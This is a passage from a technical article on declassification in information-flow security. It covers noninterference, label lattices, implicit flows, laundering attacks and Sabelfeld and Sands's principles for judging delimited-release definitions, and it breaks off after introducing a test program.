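# Declassification in information-flow security: how to specify and check the safe release of secret information

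## Information-flow control and why its strictest rule forbids useful programs

Information-flow control tracks where secret data can travel inside a program or system and stops it from reaching people who have no right to it. Declassification is a deliberate exception, in which code lowers the confidentiality label on a value so that more people may read it. Nearly every useful system declassifies something. A login screen reveals whether a typed password matches a secret one, a statistics office publishes averages of private records, and an online shop releases a file once the customer has paid for it.

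Work on the subject began in the late 1960s with time-sharing computers for classified material, and moved into compilers and programming languages from the 1970s on. It has since reached AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses calls to external tools and reads their results. The difficulty has stayed much the same. Someone has to specify the intended releases precisely enough for a machine to check that nothing else gets out.

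### What access control leaves open

Most computers protect data by access control. The operating system keeps a list of who may open a file and refuses everyone else, but the list does not control what a program does with the data after opening the file. A payroll program with permission to read the salary file can write the salaries into a public log, through a bug or through malice. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of the field's first three decades, point out that access control cannot solve this problem by itself. The owner of the file would have to grant access only to programs that will not leak it, and identifying those programs is itself the information-flow problem. Encryption has a similar gap, because the program that decrypts a message can send the plaintext anywhere.

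Computers made it harder to keep documents secret. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) compares them with the safes and pencils of a paper office, which cannot leak a document unless the person using them knowingly helps. A program can leak a classified document without its user's knowledge. While it displays the document to a cleared user, it may also save a copy for its author, who has no clearance, using only accesses that the system permits.

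### Labels, the lattice and the join

The remedy is to make the restriction travel with the data. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave this idea its standard mathematical form. Every object that can hold information, such as a file, a variable or a user's screen, has a security label, which Denning called a security class. A flow relation, written A → B, holds when information with label A may move into an object with label B.

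Denning derived the properties of this relation by requiring it to be consistent. Copying a variable to itself is harmless, so A → A must hold. If A → B and B → C, then A → C must hold, because a program could already copy the data from A to C through B.

Combined data needs a label too. For two labels A and B, the join A ⊕ B is the lowest label into which both may flow. The assignment `c := a + b` is permitted only if the join of the labels of `a` and `b` may flow to the label of `c`. A lower label would not be safe. If `b` is zero, for example, the sum equals `a`, so a destination that may not receive `a` must not receive the sum either. A finite set of labels forms a lattice if it has such a flow relation, a join for every pair of labels, and a lowest label.

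Denning's example is a database of medical, financial and criminal records. Each label is a set of these categories, and the join of {medical} and {financial} is {medical, financial}. Information may flow only to objects whose label contains at least the categories it started with. The smallest useful lattice has two labels, public (L, for low) and secret (H, for high). Information may flow from L to H (L → H) but not from H to L, and any label joined with H is H. Most of the theory of declassification uses only these two labels.

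The join can give combined information too low a label. Landwehr imagined a picture of the Statue of Liberty with a caption reading "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon". The picture and caption could each be unclassified on their own but might be top secret together. The join of two public labels is public, so the combination is also labeled public unless the designer gives the two pieces different labels beforehand, as Denning suggested for a list of names and a list of salaries.

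### Explicit and implicit flows

If `h` is a secret variable and `l` is a public one, the assignment `l := h` is an explicit flow because it copies the secret directly into a public variable. A label check catches this because H may not flow to L.

An implicit flow goes through the program's choice of what to do next. Let `h` be either 0 or 1 and run

```
l := 0;
if h = 1 then l := 1
```

No line copies `h` into `l`. Both assignments store public constants, but `l` still ends up equal to `h`. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, used a program of this shape to show that the leak happens whether or not the branch runs. If `h` is 0, the program skips the assignment, and an observer who sees that `l` is still 0 learns that `h` is 0.

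To catch such flows, a checker attaches a label to the program counter, the marker of which instruction runs next. Denning credits the idea to J. S. Fenton, who built it into the design of an abstract computer, the Data Mark Machine. On entering a conditional, the machine joins the label of the condition to the program-counter label; on leaving, it restores the old one. An assignment to `l` must then satisfy

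(label of the expression) ⊕ (program-counter label) → (label of `l`).

Inside `if h = 1 then ...`, the program-counter label is H, so the check forbids even `l := 1`. Program-counter labels are still standard. For example, the type systems in Chong's (2024) lecture notes in *Language-Based Security* include one in each typing judgement.

Doing all this while the program runs is harder than it looks, at least when labels can change with the data. Denning reproduces a counterexample of Fenton's, in which `a` is secret and `b` and `c` start out public:

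```
b := false; c := false;
if not a then c := true;
if not c then b := true
```

Suppose the machine raises a variable's label whenever secret information flows into it. If `a` is true, the first conditional does nothing, `c` stays false and public, and the second conditional sets `b` to true under a public program counter. If `a` is false, `c` becomes true and secret, the second conditional does nothing, and `b` stays false and public. In both cases `b` ends up equal to `a` but labeled public. The leak occurs because the machine raises labels only on the branch it takes, so a variable that the skipped branch would have assigned keeps its public label even though its value depends on `a`.

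One solution is to keep the program-counter label high for the rest of the run after the program tests a secret condition. This is safe, but labels then only rise, so the system eventually treats almost every result as secret. Sabelfeld and Myers call this label creep and judge that it makes purely run-time labelling too restrictive for general use.

The other cure is to examine the program before it runs, when both branches are in view. Denning and Denning built such a check into a compiler. It costs little at run time, and it can lower the program-counter label again after the conditional, because the next statement runs whatever the secret was. (If one branch can loop forever this stops being true, and whether the program halts becomes a leak of its own.) The price is some false alarms. Denning and Denning showed that no procedure can pick out exactly the secure programs, since it would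 also have to solve the halting problem, the provably unsolvable task of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. Their compiler therefore rejects some harmless programs, such as

```
if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z
```

where the flow from `z` to `y` is forbidden but the assignment can never run.

### Noninterference

Label checks are a method. Noninterference is the property they are supposed to guarantee, and its definition mentions no labels on intermediate values and no program counter. It compares two runs of the same program:

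*For all memories s and t that agree on public data, the public outputs of the program run from s and from t agree.*

Changing only the secrets must never change what a public observer sees. The program `l := h` fails because runs that start with `h` at 0 and `h` at 1 end with different values of `l`. The program `h := l + 4` passes because public information may flow into secret variables. The program `l := h; l := 0` also passes if the observer sees only final values, although a label checker would reject its first assignment. The definition is extensional, which means that it depends only on observable behaviour, not on how the program is written.

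Whether a program passes depends on what counts as observable. If an attacker can also measure running time or power consumption, those are public outputs, and a program that passed before may fail. Sabelfeld and Myers therefore treat confidentiality as relative to a model of what attackers can observe.

The name "noninterference" comes from *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982), which models a machine where many users issue commands and see outputs. A group of users G does not interfere with a user u if, for every sequence of commands, u sees the same output when G's commands are removed. According to SRI International, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer then worked, the theory has served well as a formal basis for military multilevel security, where users with different clearances share one machine.

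This is close to the two-run definition but protects something different. Deleting commands tests whether a low user can detect that secret *events* took place, such as a cleared user being logged in and working, whereas varying the memory tests whether a low user can learn secret *data*. A machine can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, suppose it holds a secret file from the moment it starts and prints the file to everyone, whatever commands arrive. Deleting the cleared users' commands doesn't change what it prints, but changing the file does. Sabelfeld and Sands note in *Declassification*, a survey that organises much of the later work on the topic, that research on programming languages mostly adopts the data view. Definitions of declassification for programs usually start from that view.

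### Three useful programs that fail

Sabelfeld and Sands give three everyday examples of deliberate release and observe that noninterference "flatly" rejects all of them.

A password check compares a public guess `g` with a stored secret `h` and shows the result:

```
l := (g = h)
```

Suppose the guess is 4071 in both memories, and the stored code is 4071 in s and 9356 in t. The memories agree on public data, but the program outputs true from s and false from t, so it violates noninterference.

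A refused login also reveals information, so the leak can't be excused on the grounds that anyone who logs in already knew the password. If the code has four digits and the attacker's first guess, 4071, is refused, the number of candidates falls from 10,000 to 9,999. The set of secret values consistent with everything the attacker has observed is called attacker knowledge, and every refusal of a new guess shrinks it. After 9,999 different wrong guesses, only one candidate is left, and the attacker has the code without ever logging in. The number of bits an attempt reveals has to be measured, but it is never zero if the guess might have been right. To satisfy noninterference, the program would have to give the same answer to a given guess whatever the password is, which would make it useless for checking passwords.

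Next, an average over secret salaries:

```
l := (h1 + h2 + h3) / 3
```

With salaries of 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000, the program prints the average, 40,000. If the last salary is 80,000 instead, it prints 50,000. The output changed although no public data did, so this program also violates noninterference. Many changes to the salaries, such as swapping two people's, leave the output the same, but noninterference must hold for every pair of memories with the same public data, so one counterexample is enough to violate it. Label checking also rejects the program, because the join of three secret labels is secret.

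Last, the release of a purchased item after payment:

```
if paid then l := item else l := 0
```

Here `paid` is public and `item` is secret. When `paid` is false, the program outputs 0 whatever the item is, so it reveals nothing about the item. When `paid` is true in both memories and the items differ, the outputs differ, so the program violates the definition. The program releases the item only after payment, but the definition still rejects it because it cannot express the exception "unless the customer has paid".

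Even a perfect analyser would reject these three programs, because their public output depends on the secret. By contrast, Denning and Denning's compiler raises false alarms that a more precise analysis might avoid by detecting that the offending line never runs.

### Declassification and endorsement

The usual way out is to keep the general rule and mark the exceptions in the program:

```
l := declassify(g = h)
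```

The comparison `g = h` has label H because `h` does. The declassify command lowers the result's label to L, which makes the assignment legal. Similarly, a programmer can declassify the average salary without declassifying the individual salaries, or declassify the item inside the branch that runs after payment. The trusted code that performs the release is called a declassifier.

Labels can also record integrity, or how much to trust the data. Sabelfeld and Myers credit K. J. Biba with observing that integrity mirrors confidentiality, since it keeps information from flowing in from the wrong sources rather than out to the wrong destinations. The counterpart of declassification is endorsement, which deliberately raises an integrity label so that the system may use the data for more purposes. The shop needs both. If `paid` comes from the customer's browser, the customer can set it to true.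 The shop's code should therefore confirm the payment with the bank before endorsing the value, and should use only an endorsed value to decide whether to send the item. Declassification and endorsement are together called downgrading.

Endorsing data means deciding to trust it, but does not prove that the data is correct. Sabelfeld and Myers note that a system can destroy the integrity of its own data by computing it incorrectly.

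### How military systems made their exceptions

Designers of military computers faced these problems well before programming languages had declassify commands. The best known military model, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed at the MITRE Corporation in the 1970s, has two main rules. A subject (roughly, a running program acting for a user) may not read information above its clearance, and it may not write information to a lower level. The second rule, known as the *-property or "no write down", stops a Trojan horse from copying a secret file into a public one. Taken literally, it also stops an officer from issuing an unclassified summary of a secret report.

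Bell and LaPadula therefore added trusted subjects, which are exempt from the *-property because they are relied on not to compromise security. In Landwehr's assessment, the model could handle reclassification, downgrading and sanitization (removing the sensitive parts of a document) only through trusted processes, and it gave little guidance on which processes should be trusted. Designers had to either give up functions that users needed or rely heavily on trusted code. Multics, a time-sharing operating system with a security design based on the model, had a similar exception. According to its design documents, nobody can change the label on an object still in use "except by privilege".

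Often a person decided what to declassify. Under the paper rules that Landwehr describes, a document's creator and a security officer had to judge whether enough had been removed from a sanitized version to release it at a lower level. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that ran in the Pentagon, carried that arrangement over to a computer. It gave every new file the highest level its creator's session had accessed so far, which is another form of label creep. For releases, it relied on users' vigilance and an audit trail of explicit downgrades. Landwehr warned that if the machine routinely overclassifies files, people will routinely downgrade them, and a mistaken or malicious downgrade becomes hard to spot among the rest.

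Other installations gave up on separating levels inside the machine. In "system high" mode, every user holds a clearance for the most sensitive data on the computer, and everyone handles all data on it at that level. An unclassified lunch menu typed on a secret machine counts as secret until a human reviewer approves its release. Reviewers miss things, but software can't easily replace them. Because the machine never kept the levels apart, neither the content nor the format of a file is reliable evidence that it is free of secret data. Landwehr doubted that anyone could write a completely general sanitization program, though he expected automated tools for highly formatted data within a few years.

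Goguen and Meseguer considered it "unnecessarily dangerous" to let a subsystem perform arbitrary actions because it is "trusted". They wanted designers to write a precise policy for how each such subsystem may interact with the rest of the system, and then verify it. Their notation can express part of such a policy, for example that secret users may affect public ones only through one particular command, but it does not limit what information that command may pass on.

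### What a declassify command leaves unproved

Writing the precise policy is the hard part. Under noninterference, the designer only has to label the inputs and outputs, and the definition determines which flows are allowed. Under declassification, someone must also judge which flows are reasonable, and the program text doesn't settle that. For example, someone has to decide that a program may reveal "wrong password" but not the password itself, or that it may release an average of five hundred salaries but not an average of two, since either of the two employees could work out the other's pay from it.

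The declassify command does not record the answers either. Compare the password check with a version that also publishes the password:

```
l := declassify(g = h)
```

```
l := declassify(g = h); m := h
```

where `m` is public. Both programs violate noninterference, so the definition no longer separates the honest one from the leaky one. A label checker would still object to `m := h`, but the meaning of its approval has changed. For programs without declassification there is a theorem behind the approval: Sabelfeld and Myers credit Dennis Volpano and colleagues with first proving, in the 1990s, that a program which passes such a check satisfies noninterference. Add a rule that waves through any expression marked declassify, and the theorem is false, with no weaker one automatically in its place. The checker will accept `l := declassify(h)`, which publishes the entire secret. It will also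 accept a program that copies some other secret into `h` just before the marked line, an abuse known as laundering, and in that case the declassify command itself looks exactly as it did in the honest program.

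## How release mechanisms are abused, and four tests for a definition of safe release

A program can obey its release policy every time and still give away the whole secret. Sabelfeld and Sands illustrate this with a policy that lets a program release at most four digits of a credit-card number per purchase, as shops often need for their logs. The policy doesn't restrict who chooses the digits. An attacker who can choose them could ask for digits 1 to 4 on the first purchase and 5 to 8 on the second, and have all sixteen after four purchases. This is laundering, and checking each purchase separately would miss it because each one stays within the limit.

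The policy could specify which digits may be released, such as the last four, so that further purchases reveal nothing new, or it could take the choice of digits away from the customer. Either change stops the attack. The policy could also allow only the logging routine to perform the release, or allow the release only after the payment has gone through. An attacker who pays for four cheap items and steers the logging routine would still get the full number under either restriction, but these restrictions guard against other abuses, such as a release from an unaudited part of the program or to someone who never pays.

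### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands turn these choices into four questions about any release: what information is released, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. They call these the dimensions of declassification.

"What" covers the content of a release, such as the last four digits of a card or the average of some salaries. Limits on quantity belong here too, since "at most four digits" is a policy about content that doesn't specify which digits.

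"Who" concerns control over declassification. In some systems each label records an owner, and only code running with the owner's authority may declassify the data. An attacker may still be able to influence that code. The stronger condition of robust declassification requires that an active attacker, who can change untrusted data or code, learn no more than a passive attacker, who only watches.

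"Where" covers two different restrictions. A policy can limit the route between labels, for example by letting secret data reach the public only through a special declassifier label, which is the idea behind intransitive noninterference. It can also limit where in the program text a release may happen.

A policy about "when" usually ties the release to an earlier event, such as a payment. It can also require that extracting the secret take an infeasibly long time, or that a leak be very improbable. Sabelfeld and Sands hesitantly classify improbable leaks under "when", reasoning that such leaks happen infrequently.

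Sabelfeld and Sands also considered "how" and "why" but rejected both. They argue that a combination of the other questions already covers how a program releases information. If only certain functions may perform the release, that restricts "where". If only the released value matters, that restricts "what". Speed falls under "when", since repeated password checks reveal the password far more slowly than printing it would. "Why" is important, but people settle it when they design the application, before anyone writes code, so Sabelfeld and Sands leave it out of definitions about programs.

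The four questions overlap. An earlier scheme had only three, and according to Mantel and Reinhard (2007), in *Controlling the What and Where of Declassification in Language-Based Security*, Sabelfeld and Sands separated "when" from "where", but the two are still hard to distinguish. Menz, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional security definitions for higher-order where declassification*, use the example of conference software that may publish the accepted papers only once the committee has decided. A policy on each paper lets the public see it only while a lock named `published` is open. If code can open and close the lock at any point, the current state of the program determines whether a release may happen, so the policy is about when. In the language that Menz and colleagues define, each opening lasts only for a marked block of code, so position in the program text determines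 whether the lock is open, and the same policy is about where.

Sands later revisited the scheme in *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* (Broberg, van Delft and Sands, 2015), which concluded that the dimensions differ in kind, that "where" and "when" often coincide, and that the two restrictions under "where" are largely unrelated. The paper proposes asking the questions separately about three parts of a policy: the flows it can ever permit, the rule that selects which flows are in force at a given moment, and the rule for changing that selection. "What" then applies only to the flows, and "who" only to the two rules.

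### Four principles

Researchers have proposed many definitions of "secure" to replace noninterference for programs that declassify. Sabelfeld and Sands offer four principles for testing such a definition, since knowing which question a policy answers does not show that its definition is good.

*Semantic consistency* requires that the verdict on a program stay the same when someone replaces a part that contains no declassification with an equivalent part. If a definition fails this test, tidying up a line of code could change the verdict from secure to insecure without changing anything an attacker sees. Sabelfeld and Sands find this fault in a definition called admissibility, which can restrict releases to a named function `f`, such as an encryption function. If `f` returns its argument unchanged, the program that outputs `f(h)` is admissible and the program that outputs `h` is not, although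 both publish the same secret. The test has to exempt parts that contain declassification. Otherwise, as Mantel and Reinhard point out, one could replace a permitted release of `h` with the plain assignment `l := h`, which computes the same result.

*Conservativity* requires that security for a program with no declassification be the same thing as noninterference. A looser definition would let through leaks that nobody authorised, and a stricter one would reject harmless programs. The stricter kind arises when a definition has a type checker built into it. Consider

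```
if h > h then l := 0
```

The assignment never runs, so the program satisfies noninterference, but a typical checker rejects it. Denning and Denning's compiler raised the same kind of false alarm. Such definitions also fail semantic consistency, because the program is equivalent to one that does nothing, which the checker accepts.

*Monotonicity of release* requires that adding a declassification to a secure program never make it insecure. Each declassify command is a permission, so adding one should only weaken the guarantee that the program has to meet. Definitions tend to fail this test when they depend on which commands are present and not on what those commands reveal. Suppose a policy allows the release of either an encrypted message or its one-time pad (the random key that decrypts it), but never both. A program declassifies the pad and also contains a declassify command for the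 message, but the second command reveals nothing about the message. If a definition only checks whether both commands are present, this program is insecure, and deleting the harmless command makes it secure. Programmers could then pass the check by removing annotations, which reviewers need to find the releases.

*Non-occlusion* requires that the presence of a declassification not mask other leaks. Schoepe, Murray and Sabelfeld (2020), in *VERONICA*, a logic for proving that concurrent programs keep their secrets, give a compact example. The policy permits the release of a person's day and month of birth, but not the year. In the notation used here, the program is

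```
if birthYear > 2000 then l := declassify(birthDay)
else l := declassify(birthMonth)
```

Both branches release a permitted value. But 23 cannot be a month, so anyone who sees it learns that the person was born after 2000. A policy that checks only whether the released value is the day or the month accepts the program, because the VERONICA definition does not itself limit what an attacker may learn at an approved declassification.

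Sabelfeld and Sands add a special case of non-occlusion, the trailing attack, which appends an insecure program that uses only fresh variables to a secure program that terminates. The result should not count as secure, because the two programs share no variables and so nothing in the first can make the second safe.

### Naive release

One definition shows why the first three principles are not enough. Sabelfeld and Sands call it naive release:

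*A program is secure if, for any two runs that start with the same public data, either the public sees the same thing in both or at least one of them executes a declassify command.*

It satisfies semantic consistency. Replacing a declassification-free part of a program with an equivalent one does not change what the public sees or whether a run reaches a declassify command, so the verdict stays the same. It also satisfies conservativity, because the second alternative never applies in a program without declassify commands, which leaves only noninterference.

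The definition satisfies monotonicity, meaning that adding a declassification to a program that passes can't make it fail. If a program with declassify commands fails, some pair of runs looks different to the public although neither run executes a declassify. Turning a declassification elsewhere in the program back into an ordinary assignment doesn't change these two runs, so the program also fails without that declassification.

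Suppose we add one line to the password check, where `g` is the guess and `h` is the password. Let `k` be another secret, such as a credit-card number, and let `m` be public.

```
l := declassify(g = h);
m := k
```

Every run executes the declassify on the first line, so every pair of runs satisfies the second alternative. Naive release therefore accepts the program, even though the program publishes the card number in full. Without the first line, the same definition rejects `m := k`. The password check masks the leak, which violates non-occlusion. The program is also a trailing attack, since the first line is secure by itself and the second line uses only fresh variables.

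The declassify need not reveal anything, or even come first. Naive release also accepts

```
m := k;
l := declassify(0)
```

because it requires only that a run execute the command at some point.

Sabelfeld and Sands invented naive release to make a point, but similar conditions appear in real verification work. *A Monadic Framework for Relational Verification* (2017) includes a declassification condition that uses a true-or-false field named `release` in the program's state. If two runs look the same to the public at the start, they must look the same at the end, unless `release` is true at the end of either run. By itself, that condition would allow the card leak, just as naive release does.

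Some such exception may be unavoidable. Menz and colleagues argue that a definition of "where" declassification must at some point stop requiring two runs to look alike, because a release can legitimately make them differ from then on. Their definition drops the requirement only after a step they call a relevant declassification, where dropping it is both necessary and safe. Working out which steps qualify is the main technical difficulty of their paper.

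The test can also catch mistakes while a definition is being designed. *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification* (2020) deals with programs that may leak information through whether they keep making progress. Its discussion of the principles identifies one clause that its definition needs for non-occlusion. Without it, the definition would have accepted programs that reach an explicit declassification after a loop controlled by a secret.

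### How much the principles prove

Sabelfeld and Sands present the principles as sanity checks and do not require every definition to satisfy them all. Some policies, such as admissibility, deliberately restrict the form of the code, so their results can depend on how a program is written. A definition that fails a test may have a vulnerability, and its designer should explain why the principle can be relaxed. When Sabelfeld and Sands applied the tests to their own earlier definitions, they found anomalies that nobody had noticed.

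Schoepe and colleagues give such an explanation. They report that their definition meets every principle except non-occlusion. They also show that, for programs that never branch on secrets the policy protects, one can write the policy so that the definition does limit what gets out. The birth-year program branches on such a secret, so this result does not apply to it.

Sometimes a principle conflicts with another property that a designer wants. Mantel and Reinhard wanted a compositional definition, under which secure parts always combine into a secure whole, so that the parts can be checked separately. Their first "what" definition is compositional but fails monotonicity. It accepts the program `h1 := 0` if the policy permits no releases, but rejects it if the policy permits the release of `h1 + h2`, because the assignment changes a sum that a later command might release. Their second definition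 accepts the program under both policies but is not compositional.

A definition that limits only what information is released can pass every test that applies to it and still permit the credit-card attack, because none of the four tests covers who chose the digits.

The principles themselves have also drawn criticism. In *A Logical Account of Secure Declassification*, Banerjee and Naumann (2006) praised the 2005 version of Sabelfeld and Sands's survey but objected that it was "only partly able to ground its informal principles in precise terms". They blamed the field's lack of a convincing account of what declassification means for a program's behaviour from start to finish. In a 2007 version, *Towards a logical account of declassification*, they and Stan Rosenberg likewise called several recent attempts at such an account inconclusive.

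Later work supports the objection, more strongly for some principles than for others. Mantel and Reinhard stated and proved the first three for their "where" definition, but found that some can sensibly be formalised in more than one way. "No declassification", for instance, can mean that the program contains no declassification command or that the policy permits no exceptions. Semantic consistency depends on which programs count as equivalent. Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg, in *Expressive Declassification Policies and Modular Static Enforcement*, assume an attacker who sees every assignment to a public variable. That attacker can distinguish `l := l` from doing nothing, although an ordinary compiler would treat them as the same. Their definition is consistent only under this unusually fine notion of equivalence, and they advise taking the principle "with a grain of salt".

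Non-occlusion is the hardest principle to define and prove. Mantel and Reinhard say that nobody can formally prove that a new definition satisfies it. Showing that a declassification masks no other leak requires an independent standard for what counts as a leak, which the new definition is itself meant to provide. *A New Enforcement on Declassification with Reachability Analysis* (2011) proves the first three principles for its own definition and omits the fourth for the same reason. The wording of the principle also varies. Banerjee and colleagues state it as the rule that adding declassification cannot make an insecure program secure. Taken literally, this would rule out the ordinary use of declassification, which turns the insecure `l := h` into a permitted `l := declassify(h)`.

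## Specifying what may be released

A policy about the content of a release has to specify which facts about a secret may become public. A checker needs a mathematical version of a rule such as "the attacker may learn whether `h` is even". The usual approach is to sort the possible values of the secret into groups and allow the attacker to learn which group the actual value is in, but nothing more about it.

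### Grouping secrets the attacker may not tell apart

The parity policy has two groups, the even numbers and the odd numbers. Sabelfeld and Sands express such a grouping as an equivalence relation, which holds between two values when they belong to the same group:

m Parity n exactly when m mod 2 = n mod 2.

So the relation holds between 4 and 10 but not between 4 and 7. Now fix a program's public inputs, and let s(m) be its public output when the secret is m. The program releases at most the parity of the secret if

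*for all m and n, m Parity n implies s(m) = s(n).*

If the policy allows only the parity of `h` to be released, the program `l := h mod 2` passes. The program `l := h mod 4` fails because 4 and 6 are both even but produce different results, 0 and 2. The program `l := 0` also passes, since the policy doesn't require the parity to be released.

The strictest policy is the relation All, which puts every value in a single group. Any two secrets must then give the same output, which is noninterference. The most permissive policy is Id, which gives each value its own group. The condition then compares each secret only with itself, so every deterministic program passes. Other policies lie in between, and splitting a group always makes a policy more permissive because it leaves fewer pairs to compare.

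The grouping also limits what an attacker can learn. If the secret is 6 and the program satisfies the parity policy, every other even number would have produced the same output, so the attacker cannot use the output to rule any of them out. The limit applies only to what the program adds to the attacker's knowledge, so an attacker who already knew that the secret was 6 or 7 can identify it from its parity. According to *Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security* (Balliu, Dam and Le Guernic, 2011), this way of describing knowledge has given the field clear reference conditions against which researchers can prove that a checking method is sound.

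### Selective dependency and partial equivalence relations

The model goes back to *Information Transmission in Computational Systems* (Cohen, 1977), which defined information flow in terms of strong dependency. A variable `b` strongly depends on `a` if two starting states that differ only in `a` lead to different final values of `b`. Restricting the starting states can remove the dependency. For example, the assignment `b := a div 20`, which uses integer division, normally passes information from `a` to `b`. But if `a` always starts between 0 and 7, `b` always ends up as 0, so no information passes.

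Cohen also warned against a tempting misuse of such restrictions. Consider

```
if a then b := 0 else b := 1
```

If `a` is always true, `b` is always 0, and if `a` is always false, `b` is always 1. Neither case transmits anything, but the whole program transmits `a`, because the value of `b` reveals which case holds. Splitting on the value of the source therefore can't prove that a program leaks nothing.

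Cohen's selective dependency, from a 1978 paper, uses the same effect. It divides the secret's possible values into subdomains and requires noninterference inside each one. The program may still reveal which subdomain the secret is in, but nothing else about it. Dividing the integers into even and odd numbers gives the parity policy.

*A Per Model of Secure Information Flow in Sequential Programs* (Sabelfeld and Sands, 1999) turns these groupings into something like types. "High" is the relation All and "low" is the relation Id. A function f has the type P ⇒ Q if, whenever P relates two inputs, Q relates the corresponding outputs. For example, a function that takes a secret x and a public y and returns (x + y, y) has a high first output and a low second one. The model can also describe partly confidential data, such as a financial database with secret entries but a public number of entries.

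"Per" stands for partial equivalence relation, which, unlike an ordinary equivalence relation, need not hold between a value and itself. Modeling programs that pass functions around as data requires such relations. The relation All ⇒ Id holds between two functions if they return the same public result even when given different secrets. It holds between the constant function 42 and itself, but not between the identity function and itself, because the identity function returns 1 for the secret 1 and 2 for the secret 2. A function has the secure type exactly when this relation holds between the function and itself.

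The model is equivalent to selective dependency for deterministic programs. Sabelfeld and Sands extended the model to programs that make nondeterministic or random choices. But a policy in either system is a relation over values, which someone has to define mathematically, separately from the code.

### Delimited release

Sabelfeld and Myers (2004), in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, let programmers define the groups with ordinary program expressions. Each expression inside a declassify command is an escape hatch, whose value the program may release. With only the levels secret and public, the definition is:

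*Let e₁, …, eₙ be the expressions under declassify in a program c. Then c is secure if, for all memories s and t that agree on public data and on the value of every eᵢ, the public outputs of c run from s and from t agree.*

When there are more than two levels, the definition applies to an observer at each level and counts only the hatches that release information to that level or below. The definition compares two runs only if both finish.

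The memories s and t are the program's initial memories, so each hatch stands for a value computed from the initial data. If s and t differ on some hatch, the policy permits the attacker to tell them apart, and the definition places no further requirement on the pair. If they agree on every hatch, the program must not reveal any difference between them. A program with no declassify commands has no hatches, so the definition reduces to noninterference.

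The salary program from earlier has one hatch:

```
avg := declassify((h1 + h2 + h3) / 3)
```

The program produces the same output for any two memories with the same average salary, so it is secure. An observer who sees an average of 40,000 can't tell who earns what, or even whether the salaries differ.

The attack overwrites everyone's salary with the first employee's before computing the average:

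```
h2 := h1; h3 := h1;
avg := declassify((h1 + h2 + h3) / 3)
```

This is laundering of the kind that a label checker accepts, and the unchanged declassify command now publishes `h1`. To show that the definition rejects the attack, Sabelfeld and Myers compare two memories in which a pair of employees have swapped salaries. With the figures used here:

| Starting memory | h1, h2, h3 | Average at the start | Honest program prints | Attack prints |
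|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 30,000, 40,000, 50,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| t | 50,000, 40,000, 30,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |

The two memories agree on the hatch, so the outputs have to agree. The attack prints different numbers and therefore fails.

A loop can make this kind of laundering much worse. In another of their examples, `h` is the money in a customer's electronic wallet, `k` is the price of an item, and `l` is the amount spent so far:

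```
if declassify(h >= k) then (h := h - k; l := l + k)
```

Running this line once reveals only whether the customer can afford the item. Now suppose the wallet holds 13, `l` starts at 0, and an attacker runs the line with prices 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first two purchases succeed and leave 1 in the wallet. The third fails and the fourth succeeds, so `l` ends at 8 + 4 + 1 = 13, the exact amount the wallet held. The definition rejects this attack because, if `k` starts at 8, the hatch `h >= k` has the same value for wallets holding 12 and 13, but `l` ends at 12 for one and 13 for the other.

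Because hatches use initial values, the definition also rejects some code that looks innocent:

```
k := 8;
l := declassify(h >= k)
```

If `k` starts at 0, the hatch is true for both `h` = 5 and `h` = 9, yet the outputs differ. The programmer has to write `declassify(h >= 8)` instead. Sabelfeld and Myers count it as an advantage that programmers must be explicit about what they release, and they illustrate it with a program much like this one:

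```
h := parity(h);
if declassify(h = 1) then l := 1 else l := 0
```

The program reveals whether `h` started as an odd number, but a reviewer who reads only the hatch would think it reveals whether `h` started as 1. The hatch has the same value for starting values of 3 and 4, since neither is 1, but the program outputs 1 for 3 and 0 for 4. The definition rejects this version and accepts one that tests `declassify(parity(h))` directly, where the hatch matches what the program releases.

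In the definition above, the programmer also writes the policy, so `l := declassify(h)` always passes and someone still has to review the hatches. Sabelfeld and Myers mention that programmers could be required to declare the hatches in a separate interface, and Mantel and Reinhard make them part of a separate policy. If that policy permits only the release of `h1 + h2`, the program `h1 := 0; l := declassify(h1 + h2)` fails because it publishes `h2`. The programmer can't fix this by adding another declassify command, because that doesn't change the policy.

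### Releases that depend on a condition

A hatch can combine secret and public data, which gives a simple form of conditional release. Take

```
m := declassify(h * l)
```

where `l` and `m` are public. If `l` is 0, the product is 0 whatever `h` is. All memories with that `l` then agree on the hatch, and the program may reveal nothing about `h`. If `l` is 3, an observer can divide the product by 3 to recover `h`, so the program may reveal `h` completely. The policy amounts to "release `h` only if `l` starts as something other than zero". Selective dependency in its original form can't express this, because it groups the secrets in the same way whatever the public data are.

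Sabelfeld and Sands give a more readable example, in which the hatch is

```
if payment > threshold then topsecret else secret
```

Here a large enough payment releases the more sensitive item, and a smaller one releases the less sensitive item. Since the hatch uses initial values, a payment that arrives while the program runs doesn't count.

van Delft and Bubel (2015), in *Dependency-Based Information Flow Analysis with Declassification in a Program Logic*, write the condition separately. Each policy entry pairs a condition with an expression, such as

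(password = guess, (salary1 + salary2) / 2)

which releases the average of two salaries if the user has entered the right password. An entry separates two starting states only if its condition holds in both and the expression has different values. This has a consequence that is easy to miss. The entry does not separate a state where the guess is right from one where it is wrong, so it doesn't permit the program to reveal whether the guess was right. That takes another entry.

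Their main example has both kinds of entry. A program decrypts a message and returns it only if the padding and the checksum are valid. One entry unconditionally releases whether both checks succeed. The other releases the message only if they do. Neither entry permits the program to reveal which check failed.

Some conditions don't fit into delimited release at all. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a program that may leak `h1` or `h2` but not both:

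```
if l then l := declassify(h1) else l := declassify(h2)
```

Each run releases one secret, but both variables are hatches, so the definition would also accept a program that published both. Any grouping of memories that lets one program release `h1` and another release `h2` must put any two memories that differ in either variable in different groups, so it also permits a program to release both. Sabelfeld and Myers suggest adding policies with an explicit "or". The hatch `if l then h1 else h2` would limit each run to one secret, but it would fix in advance which value of `l` releases which secret.

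### Two leaks that delimited release accepts

Sabelfeld and Sands tested the definition with a program containing a declassify command that never runs:

```
if true then l := h * h else l := declassify(h * h)
```

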